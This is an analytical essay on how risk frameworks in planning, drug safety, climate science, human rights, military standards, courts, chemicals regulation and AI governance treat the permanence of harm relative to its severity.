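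People who believed that IARC had only identified a hazard perceived lower risks, whichever version they read. Understanding the distinction may have reassured them, or people who weren't worried may have been readier to accept it. *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a report for the European Food Safety Authority, notes that most readers of each version took it for a risk assessment. It suggests that people may treat a hazard as a risk, but also that the word "risk" appeared too often in the version about hazards. Training may work better than a disclaimer. The same report describes a course for food-industry professionals, fewer than a third of whom could define "hazard" and "risk" beforehand. They rated their own understanding as better afterwards, but self-ratings are weak evidence of improvement.

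These studies concern health warnings, so they are only indirect evidence of how people would read "irreversible". They suggest that a label for the public needs to state the size of the harm beside its class, such as "irreversible, trivial". But adding more columns doesn't always help the public. In focus groups for *Identifying content to improve risk assessment communications within the Risk Profile*, members of the public found information about the certainty of the data too scientific and irrelevant, while professional risk managers wanted it. One member of the public asked for a colourful icon that everyone could understand at once.

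### When the proxy is good enough

Permanence is appealing as a proxy for severity because it is easy to check. Software can look up in a fraction of a second whether a tool's action is reversible, before anyone knows what is in the file or email. Estimating severity takes longer and may require someone who understands the business. Risk matrices remain popular for the same reason, despite Cox's criticisms, and the international standard that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and speed as their strengths.

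Permanence is also harder to manipulate than severity. The risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) warns that people with an agenda can get misleading ratings out of a risk matrix. A manager who wants to launch a product can easily argue a severity rating down from "major" to "moderate", but will find it harder to claim that a backup exists when it doesn't. This advantage has limits, since annotators who labelled actions in phone apps agreed far more often on the level of impact than on reversibility.

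Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) accepts that simple scoring models can outperform intuition, provided someone checks their predictions against what happens. This check would be easy to run for permanence. In the invented figures here, each organisation has had 200 incidents, 40 of them serious.

| | Home file assistant | Benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
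| Serious incidents that were irreversible | 36 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Minor incidents that were irreversible | 30 of 160 | 120 of 160 |
| Serious incidents among all the irreversible ones | 36 of 66 (55%) | 8 of 128 (6%) |

If reviewers picked incidents at random, 20% of their picks would be serious. For the file assistant, reviewing only irreversible incidents raises that share to 55% and misses just four serious cases. At the benefits agency, it lowers the share to 6%, because the irreversible incidents are mostly stray emails and the serious ones are mostly missed payments. Selecting by permanence does worse than random there because permanence and seriousness are negatively correlated. A negative correlation also makes Cox's matrix worse than random.

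Permanence is therefore an acceptable proxy for badness when:

- the permanent harms among the cases it will sort are usually the serious ones, and someone has checked this against past incidents;
- the label decides only whether a person takes a closer look, and nobody ranks harms by it or multiplies it;
- a false alarm costs little;
- a separate limit, for instance on how many people or how much money one action can affect, catches large reversible harms;
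- everyone who sees the label knows that it describes recovery.

An assistant that tidies files on a home computer can meet all of these conditions. It asks before deleting anything without a backup, the question takes one click to answer, and an action confined to one folder can't harm 20,000 households. The benefits agency fails the first condition. It would also fail the third if its system sent hundreds of emails a day, because staff who approve that many harmless emails will soon stop reading them. A cap of 100 households on any unreviewed decision would have caught case B, whatever its permanence class.

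## How risk frameworks outside AI treat permanence

Like the benefits agency and the home file assistant, older fields of risk assessment need different rules because they make different decisions. European planners and drug-safety officials record permanence separately from severity, while the US military and the engineers who design machine guards count it as part of severity. American judges won't normally halt a project before trial unless it threatens irreparable harm. Some environmental chemists want regulators to restrict chemicals for persistence alone.

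### Separate entries: planning and global risks

Before a European authority approves a quarry or a shopping centre, it often has to decide whether the developer must carry out a full environmental impact assessment. Annex III of the EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive, headed *Selection criteria referred to in Article 4(3)*, lists what officials must consider. The entries on a project's impact include:

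- its magnitude and spatial extent, such as the size of the population affected;
- its intensity and complexity;
- its probability;
- its expected onset, duration, frequency and reversibility;
- the possibility of effectively reducing it.

The annex lists reversibility on the same line as duration, but magnitude, intensity and probability are on separate lines. It contains no scores or weights. Suppose one developer wants to blast rock beside a village of 5,000 people for two years, and another wants to drain two hectares of ancient bog. Officials might require an assessment of the blasting because of the noise and how many people would hear it, and of the drainage because the bog would take thousands of years to form again. They don't have to decide which project is worse. The reason for each assessment also affects what happens next, since shorter working hours would help the village but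 not the bog.

This wording dates from 2014 and still applies. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation on speeding-up environmental assessments* (2025) would not amend the directive. EU legislators were still negotiating the proposal in November 2026, according to BILL's *Speeding-up environmental assessments*, a page on a legislation-tracking site.

The German Advisory Council on Global Change, which advises the federal government, published a more elaborate scheme in its report for 1998. The risk researchers Klinke and Renn set out the same approach in a 1999 report and a better-known 2002 paper. *A new and better way of classifying and managing risks?* summarises the full list of eight criteria: probability, extent of damage, uncertainty, geographical spread, persistency, reversibility, delay, and the potential to mobilise the public.

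Persistency is how long the damage lasts, and irreversibility means nobody can restore the state before the damage. Klinke and Renn give reforestation and cleaning polluted water as examples of restoration. Damage that people could repair but don't, such as a mistaken tax bill that nobody cancels, is therefore persistent but reversible. Klinke and Renn also connect persistency with justice between generations, so they had a moral reason for choosing a criterion that people can assess factually.

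The council sorted risks into six classes named after figures from Greek mythology:

| Class | What distinguishes it | Example | Main response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword of Damocles | Low probability, great damage | A nuclear accident | Reduce the potential for disaster |
| Cyclops | Unknown probability, great damage | An earthquake | Find out the probability |
| Pythia | Unknown probability and damage | Some uses of genetic engineering | Take precautions and do research |
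| Pandora's box | Unknown probability and damage, but widespread, persistent and irreversible | Long-lived organic pollutants | Develop substitutes |
| Cassandra | High probability and great damage, after a long delay | Climate change | Make people aware of the danger |
| Medusa | Low probability and damage, but great public alarm | Electromagnetic fields | Build trust |

Permanence matters most in the scheme's "Pandora's box" class. Even when nobody knows how probable a harm is or how much damage it would do, a regulator may know that a substance will spread and that nobody could collect it again, which is enough to begin looking for a substitute. The scheme is meant to help governments choose a type of response, and a single score for each risk would be much less useful for that purpose.

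Applying eight criteria also requires a lot of judgement. Kristensen, Aven and Ford (2006), in *A new perspective on Renn and Klinke's approach to risk evaluation*, propose a different set based on a different understanding of risk. They think these criteria would simplify and improve the description of risks.

### Severe, serious and lasting drug reactions

"Severe" and "serious" mean different things in drug safety. The distinction comes from the E2A guideline (1994) of what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree common rules. Severity is the intensity of a reaction. A reaction is serious if it kills the patient, threatens their life, puts or keeps them in hospital, or causes persistent or significant disability or a birth defect. Doctors can also classify other medically important events as serious. The guideline gives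 the example of a severe headache, which may have little medical significance.

ICH's format for electronic reports, E2B, adds an entry for the outcome. The options are recovered, recovering, not recovered, recovered with lasting effects, fatal and unknown. Three invented reactions show how the entries can differ:

| Reaction | Severity | Serious? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A migraine that passes in a day | Severe | No | Recovered |
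| An allergic reaction that needs a week in hospital | Severe | Yes | Recovered |
| Faint ringing in one ear that never stops | Mild | Probably not | Not recovered |

Seriousness determines how quickly a company has to report a reaction. During a clinical trial, it must tell regulators within seven days about an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction to the drug, and within 15 days about any other serious, unexpected reaction. The outcome is more useful later, when a doctor wants to know whether patients who had the same reaction got better.

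The separation isn't complete, because death and persistent disability both make a reaction serious. The outcome entry describes the patient at the last observation, so it isn't quite a permanence class either. "Not recovered" could mean that the damage is permanent or that the doctor filled in the form on the second day. Sienicki and Sienicki wanted to avoid this problem by reporting failure to recover by a stated date.

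### How the IPCC moved irreversibility

The IPCC's glossary defines irreversibility relative to a time scale. The IPCC also has criteria for choosing the climate dangers that most need attention. Irreversibility used to be separate from magnitude in these criteria, but in the latest version it is part of magnitude.

The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) lists seven criteria: magnitude, timing, persistence and reversibility, likelihood and confidence, the potential for adaptation, the distribution of impacts, and the importance of the system at risk. It describes magnitude, timing and persistence as largely factual, and importance as subjective. It says, for example, that people may consider one mountain snowpack more important than another of the same size if more people downstream depend on its meltwater. It adds that choosing which factual criteria to use is partly a value judgement.

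The IPCC's *Emergent Risks and Key Vulnerabilities*, a chapter of the next assessment (2014), still treated irreversibility and persistence as a separate criterion. But "persistence" now referred to causes of a risk that nobody can quickly reduce, such as chronic poverty. A danger can persist without causing permanent harm. For example, a town might flood every spring for a century even if its residents repair every house by summer.

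The IPCC's *Key Risks across Sectors and Regions*, published in 2022, uses four criteria:

- the magnitude of the consequences, which now includes their irreversibility;
- their likelihood;
- the timing of the risk, including whether the danger persists;
- the ability of people or ecosystems to respond.

In its latest report on climate impacts, the IPCC considers irreversible consequences a higher risk than temporary ones. It was still preparing the first draft of the next report in May 2026 (IPCC, 2026).

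The change makes sense because the authors needed an overall judgement of severity. They defined a key risk as a potentially severe one, and even counted likelihood towards severity. Chapter authors used the criteria to identify more than 120 key risks. The authors decided how much each criterion mattered in each case, but risks that met more criteria generally ranked higher.

As a result, permanence does less to help a small loss qualify. If the last patch of an unremarkable moss disappeared from a valley, the loss would have met a separate criterion in 2007. In 2022, its permanence was one consideration within magnitude, alongside how small the loss was. But the new list doesn't rule out double counting. The irreversibility of a species' extinction adds to its magnitude and also leaves people little ability to respond once it has happened.

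The authors separated out moral weight more fully than permanence. They refused to judge how important particular risks are because values differ, noting that some people care about preserving an archaeological site and others don't.

### Human rights: permanence twice over

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) help companies decide which abuses to address first when they cannot address them all at once. Their commentary defines the severity of an impact by its "scale, scope and irremediable character". In the UN's interpretive guide, scale means how grave the impact is, and scope means how many people it affects. Irremediable character means any limit on restoring those people to a situation at least equivalent to their previous one. The guide distinguishes restoration from compensation, which counts only as far as it can achieve restoration.

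One of these features alone can make an impact severe. Taken literally, this rule could give a trivial but permanent harm the same label as a massacre. The problem is limited because the principles apply only to harms to human rights, and trivial harms rarely qualify.

Permanence also counts separately from severity. Under Principle 24, companies should begin with the most severe impacts or those "where delayed response would make them irremediable". Suppose a factory owes 200 workers six months' wages, and 20 others are breathing silica dust, which scars the lungs. The company may consider the unpaid wages the more severe abuse so far. But it can still pay the wages next month, while nobody can repair the lung damage from another month of dust. Principle 24 gives the company a reason to deal with the dust at once, even if the dust has done less harm so far.

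A company needs to know both how bad an abuse is and how long a response can wait, and an overall severity rating would cover only the first. The UN principles solve this by counting permanence as part of severity and also treating the risk that an abuse will become permanent as a separate reason to act quickly.

### One scale for weapons, spills and injuries

The US Department of Defense uses the standard MIL-STD-882E to assess the safety of its equipment. Engineers put each possible mishap in one of four severity categories, based on injuries, environmental damage or financial losses. The table leaves out the financial thresholds.

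| Category | People | Environment |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries or illness that may put at least three people in hospital | Reversible significant impact |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one working day | Reversible moderate impact |
| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no working days | Minimal impact |

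For environmental harm, permanence alone can move a significant impact from critical to catastrophic. This can change who decides whether to accept the risk, because a mishap's level in the standard's risk matrix determines how senior that official must be. For example, a fuel spill with a "remote" probability is a medium risk if its significant impact is reversible, and the programme manager can accept it. If the impact is irreversible, the risk is serious and the decision has to go to a more senior executive.

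A common scale is convenient because the same official may have to weigh a burned technician against a polluted bay and a wrecked aircraft. But the category alone doesn't show why a harm was placed in it. "Critical" could describe one mechanic with a permanently stiff hand, who may need a different job, or three who spend a week in hospital and recover completely.

The current version of the standard is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). The Department of the Air Force (2026) was still using the standard's risk levels in May. Officials have considered a successor. By 2024 a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, according to slides from NDIA, a defence-industry association.

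### What two injuries show about machine guards

ISO 13849-1, whose current edition dates from 2023, covers the parts of a machine's control system that keep people safe, such as a light beam that stops a press when someone reaches in. The designer has to decide how reliable this protection must be, and makes three choices between two options:

- **Severity:** S1 for a slight, normally reversible injury, or S2 for a serious, normally irreversible injury or death.
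- **Exposure:** F1 if people are seldom or briefly exposed to the hazard, or F2 if they are exposed often or for long periods.
- **Avoidance:** P1 if people could avoid the harm under some conditions, or P2 if they could hardly ever avoid it.

The answers determine a required performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest). The standard's guidance gives bruises and uncomplicated cuts as examples of S1, and amputation and death as examples of S2. These examples are in a sensible order, but others aren't.

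Suppose one machine can break both of an operator's legs and another can cut off the tip of a little finger. The legs heal completely after nine months, but the fingertip never grows back. The disability weights below are invented, and both machines are rated F2 and P2.

| | Both legs broken | Tip of little finger lost |
|---|---|---|
| Disability weight | 0.3 | 0.002 |
| Duration | 0.75 years | 40 years |
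| Healthy years lost | 0.225 | 0.08 |
| Class, read literally | S1, slight | S2, serious |
| Required performance level | c | e |

The operator loses almost three times as many healthy years to the broken legs as to the lost fingertip, even counting 40 years of life without the fingertip. Yet under the literal reading, the broken legs are the slight injury. Level c allows up to three dangerous failures per million hours of operation, while level e allows fewer than one per ten million. The protection for the legs could therefore fail up to 30 times as often as the protection for the fingertip.

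A careful engineer would probably avoid this ranking, because a machine strong enough to break both legs might well kill someone, which would justify S2. A related standard, IEC 62061, has four levels of severity and lists broken limbs together with lost fingers as irreversible, although most broken bones heal. Both solutions rank the injuries more sensibly, but the IEC one works only because it doesn't use "irreversible" in its ordinary sense.

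Reversibility is therefore a proxy for severity here, and quite a good one, because a machine usually endangers one operator at a time and the permanent injuries it causes are often the worst. The proxy fails mainly for painful injuries from which people recover. Directly judging whether an injury is slight or serious would avoid these mistakes.

### Irreparable harm in American courts

American courts consider permanence when someone asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from doing something until after a trial. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the person asking must show four things:

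- they are likely to win the case;
- they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardships is in their favour;
- the order is in the public interest.

When judges decide whether to issue an injunction before trial, they consider a harm irreparable if money paid after the trial couldn't make good the loss. The test suits this decision because the decision is about timing. Judges who issue an injunction before hearing all the evidence may stop someone who turns out to have done nothing wrong. If money could put things right later, they can wait until they know more.

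The test can therefore exclude some painful losses. In *Sampson v. Murray* (1974), a government employee wanted to keep her job while she challenged her dismissal. The Supreme Court held that a temporary loss of income does not usually count as irreparable if the employee can recover the money later.

By this reasoning, the families in case B, who go without benefits for three months, might get no injunction. But judges can also consider what happens to people while they wait. In *Lopez v. Heckler* (1983), a federal appeals court reasoned that later repaying disability benefits the government had stopped would not make up for the hardship in the meantime. A Supreme Court justice soon suspended part of the order that restored the benefits. The outcome in case B could depend on whether a judge considered only the delayed payments or also the hardship they caused, such as missed meals.

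*Winter* also shows that irreparable harm is not enough by itself. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the US Navy's use of sonar in training off California because they believed it injured whales and other marine mammals. The lower courts had accepted a "possibility" of irreparable harm if the rest of the case was strong, but the Supreme Court required such harm to be likely. The Court then held that even if the groups had shown irreparable injury, the public interest in realistic training outweighed it, and it lifted the restrictions the Navy had challenged.

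Judges deciding whether to grant an injunction consider probability when they ask whether irreparable harm is likely, and they consider severity and moral weight mainly when they compare hardships and assess the public interest. They can refuse an injunction if there is no irreparable harm, but showing such harm doesn't guarantee that they will grant one.

### Restricting chemicals because they last

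The most direct use of permanence would be to let it trigger restrictions by itself. *Why is high persistence alone a major cause of concern?* (Cousins, Ng and colleagues, 2019) proposes this for some chemicals. A chemical is persistent if it breaks down slowly in the environment. Chemists measure persistence by half-life, the time it takes for half of the chemical to break down. If the half-life is five years, a quarter of the chemical remains after ten.

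European law mostly treats persistence as a problem only in combination with other properties. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, a persistent substance can be of "very high concern" if it is also toxic and builds up in living things. A very persistent substance can qualify without being toxic if it builds up very readily. Cousins and colleagues want high persistence to be sufficient, whatever a chemical's other known properties.

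They argue that because nobody can test a chemical for every possible effect, some harmful effects will come as a surprise. A ban soon ends people's exposure to a short-lived chemical, but it doesn't remove a highly persistent one that is already in the environment. People can clean up the worst sites at great expense, but they can't clean the oceans.

The amount in the environment also grows for much longer. If people release a chemical at a constant rate E and it disappears only by breaking down, the amount eventually levels off at:

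M = E × t½ / ln 2

Here t½ is the half-life and ln 2 is about 0.69. A half-life a thousand times longer leads to a thousand times as much of the chemical. Cousins and colleagues checked this with a simple model of the world's air, soil and surface water, in which some of each chemical also escapes into the deep ocean, deep soil and upper atmosphere. They compared half-lives of 2 days and 2,000 days:

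| | Half-life of 2 days | Half-life of 2,000 days |
|---|---|---|
| Amount after levelling off | About 6,900 mol | 3.7 to 4.1 million mol |
| Time to level off | 20 days | 33 to 48.5 years |

The ranges cover two chemicals, one of which binds much more strongly to soil. After ten years, that chemical's concentration in soil was 84,000 times higher than that of its short-lived equivalent, and still rising. In another run, releases increased every year for ten years and then decreased every year for ten more. The short-lived chemical's concentration rose and fell with the releases, but the persistent one kept building up for more than four years after releases peaked, and much of it remained long after they stopped.

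Cousins and colleagues support the argument with two historical examples. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock concluded that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, posed "no conceivable hazard". Scientists soon discovered that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which will take decades to recover. Polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), another group of persistent industrial chemicals, may have cost the European Union up to €75.3 billion between 1971 and 2018.

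Under the proposal, regulators would first divide a highly persistent chemical's uses into essential and non-essential ones, rather than ban it automatically. A use is essential if people's health or safety depends on it and there is no feasible alternative. Regulators would phase out the non-essential uses first and try to prevent the essential ones from releasing the chemical. Cousins and colleagues suggest a half-life of about six months to illustrate "high" persistence, but leave the legal threshold for later.

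A chemical can cause permanent harm without being persistent. Methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, breaks down quickly in water, but it permanently damaged many survivors' lungs and eyes. A rule based only on persistence would miss this gas. Cousins and colleagues' proposal would keep the existing rules on toxicity, so regulators could still restrict such a substance.

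### Is persistence enough?

Scheringer and Cousins (2026), in *Is Persistence a Hazard?*, call persistence a hazard in its own right because it increases the dose and prolongs the exposure. Critics often object that sand, water and nitrogen are persistent too. Scheringer and Cousins answer that they are concerned with organic chemicals, nearly all of which are toxic at some dose. But they also write that the concern is persistence "in combination with adverse effects", which fits the 2019 paper's description of persistence as a "placeholder or proxy for effects". Even the strongest supporters of acting on persistence alone do so because they expect some harm that they can't yet identify.

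They also point out that regulators have often underestimated that harm. PFOA is one of the PFAS, the "forever chemicals" in products such as non-stick pans. West Virginia's 2002 guideline allowed 150 micrograms of it per litre of drinking water. The later national limit is 4 nanograms, 37,500 times lower. Someone relying on the 2002 guideline would have had little reason to worry about a chemical that would still be in the water decades later.

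The Chemical Industries Association, which represents British manufacturers, argues that persistence alone is not enough to assess a risk and that regulators should first investigate further. This is right for estimating how much harm a chemical will do, but Cousins and colleagues want a rule for the period before anyone can make a good estimate, when an investigation may take decades and the chemical is building up. The association also points out that durability is useful, for example in stabilisers that have to protect materials from sunlight for 12 to 15 years. The exception for essential uses only partly answers this objection, since many useful products aren't necessary for health or safety.

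The practical objections are harder to dismiss. The association says that results from tests of how fast a chemical breaks down vary widely with the samples and conditions. In *Making persistence assessment work*, Tolls (2022) of the chemical company Henkel notes that about 8,600 substances registered under REACH might need assessments and questions whether there are enough experts to do them. These problems make permanence harder to check, which weakens one of its main advantages as a proxy.

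The historical argument also relies on a biased sample. Cousins and colleagues reason that many known persistent chemicals did serious damage, so others very probably will too, but people study CFCs and PCBs so closely because they did damage. A fairer test would be to list every highly persistent chemical in use in 1960 and count how many have caused serious harm since.

The argument from irreversibility doesn't depend on that count. Even if only one persistent chemical in twenty proved harmful, a mistake about a persistent chemical would be much harder to correct than a mistake about a short-lived one. Like option value, this is a reason for caution, and its strength depends on what people lose by waiting. The case for doing without persistent chemicals is strong for ski wax and weak for a medical device that has no substitute.

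Industry rejects the idea and policymakers are undecided, according to *Explained* (2026) by ChemSec, a group that campaigns against hazardous chemicals.

### Matching the design to the decision

Officials tend to count permanence as part of severity when they need one answer about many kinds of harm, such as who must approve a weapon's risks. They tend to keep it separate when it calls for a different response, as with the village and the bog. Permanence can also decide, or nearly decide, whether to act before the facts are known. But the same kind of decision doesn't always lead to the same treatment of permanence. The IPCC was choosing the most important climate dangers in both 2007 and 2022, and it put irreversibility in different places.

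| Framework | Decision | Place of permanence |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive, Annex III | Does a project need a full environmental assessment? | Separate from magnitude, intensity and probability |
| Klinke and Renn | What type of response does a risk need? | Separate from damage, probability and duration |
| Drug-safety reporting | How soon must a company report a reaction, and what happened to the patient? | Mostly in the outcome, though lasting disability also makes a reaction serious |
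| IPCC, 2007 | Which vulnerabilities to climate change are key? | Separate from magnitude and likelihood |
| IPCC, 2014 | Which climate risks are key? | Separate from magnitude and probability |
| IPCC, 2022 | Which climate risks are key? | Inside magnitude |
| UN Guiding Principles | Which abuses should a company deal with first? | Inside severity, and also a separate reason to act quickly |
| MIL-STD-882E | Who has to accept a risk? | Inside severity |
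| ISO 13849-1 | How reliable must a machine's protection be? | The dividing line between two levels of severity |
| US preliminary injunctions | Should a court step in before the trial? | Necessary but not sufficient |
| Cousins and colleagues | Should regulators restrict a chemical? | Sufficient by itself, with exceptions for essential uses |

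## How AI risk frameworks treat permanence

AI frameworks treat permanence in the same three ways as the older fields. Some record it separately, some count it as part of severity, and some make it a condition for acting. One organisation may use more than one of these approaches. For example, in their 2024 paper for the OECD, Perset and Aranda keep reversibility apart from severity in a table but combine the two in a definition.

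### An entry that never reached the form

The table lists eleven dimensions of harm, drawn from more than 30 frameworks and laws: type, level of severity, scope, geographic scale, tangibility, quantifiability, materialisation, reversibility, recurrence, impact and timeframe. Severity can have any number of levels, but a harm can only be marked as reversible or irreversible. An analyst could easily record the lost photographs in case C as irreversible, modest in severity and limited to one family. Case B, the three months without benefit payments, is harder to record because only some of its effects are reversible, and the table has no option for partly reversible harms.

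Perset and Aranda expected a later framework for reporting incidents to cover reversibility, but the one the OECD published in 2025 does not. The OECD found 88 possible criteria in four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and a portal for product recalls. It kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four resources and added 19 that supplied other useful details. Of the 17 criteria that described the harm, it kept four: the harm's severity, its type, its size in figures, and whether someone had misused the system. Of these four, only severity and type are mandatory.

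The nearest thing to permanence is an optional entry for action taken, which includes "remediation" as a choice. This records what people did, which may differ from what they could have done. After Apple's staff recovered Nick Davidov's photographs, someone reporting the incident could have ticked "remediation". A blank entry could mean that the files are gone forever, that nobody tried to recover them, or that the person reporting skipped the question.

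People can still mention permanence in the written description, but researchers would have to read a lot of descriptions to find out what share of reported incidents did irreversible damage. Countries that set up their own reporting systems can adjust the framework, so any of them could add the missing entry for permanence.

### "Serious and irreversible"

Permanence still affects the form indirectly, because "serious incident" is one of the choices for severity. Perset and Aranda define a serious AI incident as one that leads to any of these harms:

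- a death, or serious harm to health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure;
- a serious violation of human rights, or a serious breach of laws that protect certain rights;
- serious harm to property, communities or the environment.

Under this definition, only the disruption of infrastructure has to be irreversible. The definition closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the amendments of July 2026 left the wording on irreversible disruption in place.

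Under the EU's definition, if an AI system cut off a city's electricity for two days before engineers fully restored it, the power cut would probably not be a serious incident by itself. The disruption would be serious but reversible, so it wouldn't meet the definition's criterion for disruption of infrastructure. The incident could still qualify in another way, for instance if a patient died when medical equipment failed or if businesses lost enough stock.

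The rule for health is much broader. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents, published in September, counts both temporary and permanent impairments of a bodily function as serious harm to health, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). A warehouse worker losing the use of one hand for a month could therefore count as a serious incident, while a two-day blackout across a city might not.

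The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure, compared with ten days for a death and 15 for most other serious incidents. Death is also permanent, so permanence can't be the only reason for the shorter deadline. A more likely reason is the danger that a failure will spread to other power stations or water networks. Two days may be too short to find out whether the damage can be repaired. The Act allows companies to send an incomplete report first, but they may still have to decide whether a disruption is irreversible when they know only that engineers haven't fixed it yet.

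### Five conditions at once

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out which dangerous abilities the company tracks most closely in its AI models. OpenAI tests for these abilities and prepares safeguards in advance. An ability qualifies if it creates a risk that meets all of these criteria:

- **Plausible:** there is an identifiable way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests can show how close a model is to having the ability.
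- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm immediately, or the harm is inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

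OpenAI credits Meta's framework for advanced AI with informing this list. Its logic is:

tracked = plausible AND measurable AND severe AND net new AND (instantaneous OR irremediable)

A risk must meet every criterion to qualify, so permanence cannot make up for a lack of severity. The parking memo is irreversible but kills nobody, so an ability to send such memos would not qualify. Because the last criterion contains an "or", a risk can also qualify without being permanent. The outcomes in this table are invented, and all are large enough to count as severe.

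| Outcome | Immediate? | Irremediable? | Meets the last criterion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cyberattack stops all card payments and does $300 billion of damage before banks restore them | Yes | No | Yes |
| An untreatable virus spreads for a year before it kills thousands | No | Yes | Yes |
| An explosion kills 5,000 people | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A fraud builds up to $300 billion over ten years, but the authorities can stop it and recover the money at any point | No | No | No |

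The criterion therefore excludes only harms that are both slow and remediable. People have the time and the means to intervene in those cases, which is probably why the framework joins two different properties with an "or".

"Irremediable" also has a narrower meaning than "permanent". OpenAI's test is whether anyone could still prevent the harm after the initial failure, not whether anyone could repair it afterwards. Suppose a laboratory accident releases a virus that would kill thousands of people over the next year without a vaccine, but a vaccine is ready. The deaths would be permanent, but they aren't inevitable, so the outbreak may not meet the criterion.

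In 2025 OpenAI began tracking AI self-improvement as a separate category, covering the ability of AI to speed up AI research, partly because it considered the risk "potentially irremediable". The worry is that a sudden acceleration would bring new dangers faster than people could find and correct them, even though the acceleration itself wouldn't injure anyone.

A summary can easily lose the "or" in the framework's last criterion, that the danger is immediate or irreversible. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* correctly reports that an ability must meet all five criteria, including this one, but it also describes the framework as focused on "severe, novel, and irreversible harm". The attack on card payments in the table meets the last criterion but would not fit that description.

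In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after a forthcoming model, Astra, came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the threshold.

OpenAI's second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, doesn't require harms to be immediate or irremediable, so it can include slower and more repairable ones. OpenAI published it in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU. It covers risks of severe harm, including more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for most of these risks. One category is harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to sway elections. OpenAI had moved the related risk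 of persuasion out of the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025.

### A supporting reason in the EU's code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025) gives companies a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. Its strictest part, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies to the most advanced models and concerns "systemic" risks. Such a risk has three essential characteristics:

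- it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models;
- it has a significant impact on the EU market;
- its impact can spread at scale.

Six other characteristics help make a risk systemic but are not essential. The risk may grow with a model's abilities or with its reach, take effect quickly, set off other risks, be difficult or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people or events to do disproportionate damage.

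Speed and permanence are separate items here, whereas OpenAI combines them in one criterion. A company can therefore record that a risk is fast but reversible, or slow but permanent. "Difficult or impossible to reverse" is a broad category that includes changes people could remedy only with extraordinary effort, resources or time. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme for AI agents, it would cover most of R3 as well as R4.

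The code doesn't give the contributing characteristics any weights or require a minimum number of them. Suppose a company worries that AI-written forgeries will fill the world's historical archives. Historians might never be able to separate all the forgeries from the real documents, which is a reason to consider the risk systemic, but another company could give that reason much less weight. The characteristics matter most for unusual risks like this one, because the code already specifies several risks that every company has to consider, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and large cyberattacks.

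The code's definition of "resolved" could mislead someone looking for information about permanence. An incident is resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to deal with the remaining systemic risk. An incident in which a patient died can therefore be resolved, although nobody can reverse the death.

### Harms that never count as easily reversible

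Article 7 of the AI Act covers how the Commission decides whether to add a use of AI to the Act's list of high-risk uses. Systems on the list have to meet stricter rules. The text adopted in 2024 treats severity and permanence as separate factors for the Commission to consider. One factor is the potential extent of the harm, including its intensity and the number of people it could affect. Another is how easily someone could correct or reverse the outcome with the available technical solutions.

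The article then adds an unusual rule that an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible. Read literally, this includes a rash that clears up in three days. People could investigate how easily an outcome can be reversed, but the rule settles this by law, based on the kind of harm, which has more to do with moral weight than with recovery.

The rule makes sense because, without it, the developer of a benefits system like the one in case B could argue that the system's mistakes are easy to reverse, since the agency can always repay the money.

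But the rule also makes the factor much less useful. The Commission can add a use to the list only if it poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The harms that matter most to the decision therefore all count as not easily reversible under the rule, and the factor will be the same for almost every candidate. To distinguish a system that might cause a rash from one that might blind people, the Commission has to rely on the extent of the harm. A narrower rule, such as one stating that later payment does not make a harm reversible, could have had the same benefit.

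### Permanence inside severity

Other AI frameworks follow the human-rights and military standards that count permanence as part of severity. Anthropic's constitution for its AI model Claude (January 2026) describes the character and judgement that the company wants Claude to have. It lists several considerations for Claude to weigh when a request could lead to harm. The severity and reversibility of the harm form one consideration, and its probability is another.

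This suits Claude's decision about whether to help, because Claude has to reach one overall judgement, usually within seconds, and nobody has to compare its reasons across thousands of cases. Elsewhere, the constitution gives permanence its own role. It advises Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions when working independently, because the moment before such an action is usually the best time to stop and ask a person. Its discussion of illegitimate attempts to seize power mentions the scale of the power and the reversibility of the harm as separate considerations.

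HUDERIA is a method for assessing AI systems from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. Assessors consider the scale, scope and reversibility of a possible effect on human rights, as well as its probability. The first three closely match the parts of severity in the UN Guiding Principles, so HUDERIA has the same strengths and weaknesses as the Principles.

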